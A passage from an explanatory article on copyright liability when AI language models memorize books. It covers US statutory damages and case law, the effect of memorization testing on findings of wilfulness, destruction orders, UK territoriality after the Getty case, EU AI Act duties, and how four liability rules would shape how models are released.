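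The main disadvantage is that nobody would know in advance what counts as reasonable. Wei and colleagues hope technical guidelines could gradually make the standard more predictable. Large companies could hire statisticians to defend their choices, but a university laboratory might not release its model. An author would also get nothing if a careful developer released her book by accident, even though readers could extract it just as easily as if the developer had been careless.

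### Fifty books and a million downloads

American copyright owners can claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of any loss. Statutory damages are normally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. One award covers all of a defendant's infringements of that work, however many copies the defendant made.

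| | Per work | 50 works | 50 works, if each of a million downloads counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $750 | $37,500 | $37.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 trillion |
| Maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $7.5 million | $7.5 trillion |

The last column does not reflect how the law works. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), record companies asked for a separate award for every LimeWire user who had infringed a recording, but the judge allowed only one award per recording. In *Friedman v. Live Nation* (2016), a photographer wanted separate awards for the many shops that had sold shirts with his pictures, and an appeals court refused because he hadn't sued the shops.

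A large number of downloads can still increase the total. A court may award more within the range if the developer distributed the work widely, and each company that downloads the model could be liable separately. If publishers sued a thousand such companies and won the minimum for all 50 books each time, they would get $37.5 million, but the downloaders would pay most of it. Actual losses would probably be small. If one downloader in a thousand extracted a $10 novel instead of buying it, a million downloads would cost the publisher $10,000.

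Much larger figures have come from counting more works. *the rare bug is an existential threat* quotes a warning by Cooper and colleagues that a million downloads of Llama could count as a million infringing distributions and that statutory damages could reach nearly $1 billion. That total is 3% of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 multiplied by $150,000, or about $900 million, and doesn't depend on the number of downloads. It assumes that the owners had registered all of those books in time and that every infringement was wilful.

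A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training may be willing to pay even $7.5 million to release a model. The copy rule is much more threatening than the easy-extraction rule mainly because it could cover thousands of books instead of ten.

### Paying for what the test found

Testing can make the company's legal position worse. If it publishes the weights after finding the 50 books, a court could call the infringement wilful, which would raise the maximum statutory damages from $1.5 million to $7.5 million. If it had never looked, it might persuade a court that it was an innocent infringer, and the minimum could fall to $200 per work, or $10,000 in total. British import liability also discourages testing, because it depends on what the importer knew or had reason to believe.

 

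The British wording, given in the summary of the Getty case in Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, makes it somewhat harder for a developer to escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant, because a developer that has read about memorization has reason to suspect it. American courts can likewise treat reckless disregard as wilful. But a general suspicion is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a test report listing 50 titles, so a company's lawyers may still advise against testing.

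Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable test would have found, whether or not the developer ran one. They could also protect developers that test and then fix what they find. Wei and colleagues mention a scheme modelled on the American notice-and-takedown rules for websites. It would suit an API, where the company can add a book to its filter the same day it receives a complaint. For a released model, the company could only take down the file and publish a corrected version.

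### What a destruction order can reach

Courts can also order a company to stop infringing or to destroy infringing copies. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for courts not to order destruction, and the Copyright Act leaves the decision to the judge. If the dispute concerned 50 books in a model trained on trillions of tokens, a judge would probably prefer to order payment, a filter or a corrected version of the model.

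The output rule would not completely remove this risk. Section 503(b) covers infringing copies and the plates, moulds, tapes and other articles "by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". If a model's outputs infringe, a claimant could argue that the weights are such an article, even if they aren't a copy themselves.

A court order binds the company and those who act together with it, but not a stranger who downloaded the model months earlier. An order to destroy a model is therefore a greater threat if the model is closed, since the company may have the only copies. Copies of a published model would survive, although its developer would still have to pay damages and stop distributing it. A company that cares more about keeping its model in use than about damages has a reason to publish before the case is decided.

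### Training abroad

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the collapse of Getty's claim about training that British copyright law will not reach companies that train their models abroad. On the High Court's reading, those companies can then offer the weights in Britain as long as the models contain no copies. A company that trained the same model in London could be sued over every work it copied to train it. If the company moved its training abroad to avoid this, Britain would lose the laboratory and British authors would be no better off.

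This freedom doesn't extend to memorized works, so a company that trains a model elsewhere and sells it in Britain still has reason to remove duplicates from the training data and test the model for memorization.

If Getty wins its appeal, training abroad will no longer protect companies that publish weights from liability. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that the judge who gave permission to appeal saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general. An API on foreign servers would probably remain lawful, so the law would then discourage releasing weights in Britain more than training on British works.

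The EU has tried to avoid this problem by attaching duties to offering a model. A recital of the AI Act says that a developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU should have a copyright policy, wherever it trained the model. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties, and it is uncertain how far EU copyright rules can apply to copying done outside the EU.

### What the EU already requires

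Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights are public and people may freely use, change and share the model. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the copyright policy is compulsory for every general-purpose model a developer places on the EU market. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1, but the model probably doesn't qualify for the exemption because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

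A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its drafts shifted from regulating memorization to regulating outputs. According to Taylor Wessing's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the second draft prescribed measures against "overfitting" (fitting the training data too closely). Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* reports that the third draft required only reasonable efforts to stop a model memorizing so much that it repeatedly produced infringing outputs. Communia (2025) notes that the final version has no measure aimed at memorization in the model. Developers who sign it promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs.

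Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions. For open-source models, they must instead warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited, according to Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act*. A warning takes little effort to write and will not stop anyone who wants to extract a novel. The promise about safeguards still applies, but a downloader can remove most of them.

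A developer can therefore follow the Code and still lose a case in Munich, where the court looked for copies in the weights. A developer releasing a model in Germany has to plan for something close to the copy rule, even though the Code mostly reflects the output rule.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties that no open-source licence removes. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, needed about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter version needed nearly 4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect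 the models against attack. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a separate chapter on managing these risks.

These duties are an example of the product rule, but they target dangers such as weapons, not copied novels. They depend on computing power, which is a poor guide to memorization because the model that can recite *Harry Potter* is the one below the threshold.

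The table shows what each rule would encourage under each way of offering a model.

| | API display | Hosted inference | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rule | License or leave out well-known works; keep the weights in countries with a more lenient rule | The operator makes its own copy, so it looks for licensed models or a promise to cover its costs | Withhold the weights unless nearly all the training data is licensed or out of copyright |
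| Easy-extraction rule | Test for well-known works; add filters in case courts take them into account | Choose models that have passed such a test | Remove what people can easily extract, leave a margin for better methods, then release |
| Output rule | Spend on filters and leave memorized text in the weights | The operator needs its own filter | Release the weights and leave most of the liability to downloaders |
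| Product rule | Record training decisions, test, filter and correct problems as they appear | The operator is responsible for its own safeguards | Test more thoroughly before release, because later corrections don't reach existing copies |
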